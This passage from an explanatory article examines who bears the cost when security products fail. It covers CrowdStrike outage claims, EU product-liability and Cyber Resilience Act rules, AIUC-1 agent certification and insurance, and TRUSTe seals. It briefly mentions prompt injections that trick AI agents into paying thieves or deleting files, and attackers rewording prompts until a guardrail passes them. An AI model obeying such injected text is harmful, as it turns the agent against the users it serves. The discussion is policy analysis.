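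CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and on its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Other airlines recovered faster. Delta may therefore have to show how much of the $500 million in losses came from the faulty update and how much from its own computers.

Most of the cost seems to have stayed with the customers and their insurers. United Airlines put its covered loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $113.7 million and claimed on its own insurance, which started after the first $50 million. If that $50 million comes out of the covered loss, the insurers' share was about $64 million. Seven insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), and United sued the eighth, Homesite, over $5 million. Homesite argues that United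 would be paid twice for the same loss, according to Romero's *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (2026). United did not sue CrowdStrike in that case.

CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million of expenses related to the outage over two financial years, after insurance. That figure includes legal and professional fees. The company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and said its insurers would cover them entirely. Courts have dismissed a shareholder suit and passengers' claims against the company, though the dismissal of the passengers' claims is subject to an appeal.

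The CrowdStrike outage was unusually easy to trace, since millions of computers crashed at once and the company's president publicly admitted that it had done something "horribly wrong". A missed prompt injection would leave a customer with much less evidence. The customer would have to discover the theft, show that the guardrail processed the malicious text, and then show that a competent guardrail would have blocked it. The vendor could correctly answer that every guardrail misses some attacks, and point to the licence terms that state this.

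It is also unclear who else would be liable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents and that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI's actions as an open legal question. A customer whose agent pays the wrong account could blame the agent's maker, the model's developer or the guardrail's vendor.

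### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give individuals a claim for compensation that no licence can cap. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the maker's servers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. A person harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

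A missed attack could count as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If its very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider, among other things, any failure to fulfil that purpose, such as a smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire. A vendor isn't liable for every miss, because nobody is entitled to expect an antivirus or a guardrail to catch everything. But courts also consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a vendor that advertises near-perfect detection makes it easier for a customer to argue that a miss was a defect.

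The directive covers a narrow range of losses, however. Individuals can claim for injury, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. If an attacker tricks a household's agent into deleting the family's photographs while Norton's Safe AI is running, the family may have a claim. If the agent instead sends €5,000 to a thief or forwards the family's medical letters, they probably have no claim under the directive, although they might under other laws. A company whose agent pays a false invoice has no claim under the directive.

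The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including antivirus programs. Most of its rules apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents that affect the product on a similar timetable.

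These duties would apply if criminals found a bug that let them switch off an antivirus or run their own code through it. It is less clear whether they apply when an attacker rewords a prompt until a guardrail lets it through. The attacker has exploited a weakness, but one that every guardrail always has, and a vendor could say the product was working as designed, as Anthropic did with attacks on auto mode. Many guardrails are also cloud services, which the act covers only when they form part of a product. Authorities will therefore probably hear much more about software flaws than about the attacks a guardrail misses, which matter more to customers.

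### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

Insurance could make someone other than the customer watch for missed attacks. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with linked insurance. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. An accredited outside auditor, such as Schellman, checks the controls of the company seeking certification. The company's agent also goes through technical tests, including attempts to manipulate it, and the company must repeat these tests at least every three months to keep its certificate.

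The company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate pays for the audit, the same arrangement Anderson criticised in government security certification. AIUC-1 also certifies agents, not the products that protect them, so a pass is little help to a buyer choosing a guardrail.

Insurance is supposed to give insurers a financial reason to tell well-protected agents from badly protected ones. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 a year for $5 million of cover. If a well-protected agent has a 1% chance of causing a full claim in a year and a badly protected one has a 4% chance, the insurer would expect to pay $50,000 a year on the first and $200,000 on the second. A laboratory that charges $30,000 for a certificate earns the same from either agent, and earns nothing if it drives the customer away.

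An insurer can also learn from experience that a single customer doesn't have. A company with one agent might go ten years without an incident under either kind of protection. An insurer with 100 clients under each would expect five claims from the first group and 20 from the second over five years. It could then charge the second group more, or insist on the permission limits that the first group used. Claims records would be better evidence than a laboratory's score, because they come from attacks that real attackers chose.

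This depends on the insurer bearing the losses. Young underwriting firms often write policies with other insurers' capital and earn a commission on the premiums, which gives them a reason to sell as many policies as possible, much as a laboratory wants to sell logos. AIUC also wrote the standard and benefits if customers demand it. A narrow policy can leave the insurer with little at stake too. CrowdStrike gives its Falcon Complete customers a warranty that covers certain breach costs, subject to conditions, and has insured itself against claims under it. It reported no material costs from its warranties, which could mean there were few breaches or that the conditions excluded most of them.

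Claims on agent insurance may also arrive all at once. A new attack on a widely used AI model could hit most of an insurer's clients in the same week, as the Falcon update hit several airlines on one day. If 200 clients each had $5 million of cover, the insurer could owe $1 billion. It would probably then exclude such attacks, and its clients would end up arguing over the wording of an endorsement, as United did with Homesite.

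### When the seal attracts the wrong sites

TRUSTe sold an earlier kind of certificate, a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that McAfee bought in 2006. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, for example because they sent spam or offered unwanted software.

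This is probably because a seal helps a site with something to hide much more than it helps a well-known shop. Careful checks would fail the bad sites and keep the seal meaningful, but TRUSTe relied mostly on what sites said about themselves, so bad sites passed. The Better Business Bureau, an American business association, checked more strictly, and sites with its seal did not have this problem, which suggests the checks mattered. In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with skipping its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

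AIUC-1's repeated tests are a much better safeguard than TRUSTe's questionnaires. But the companies that gain most from the certificate may again be those that customers have reason to doubt, and those companies pay the auditors who decide whether they pass. AIUC could show whether it has avoided TRUSTe's problem by publishing how many applicants fail and how often certified agents lead to insurance claims compared with uncertified agents covered by other insurers.
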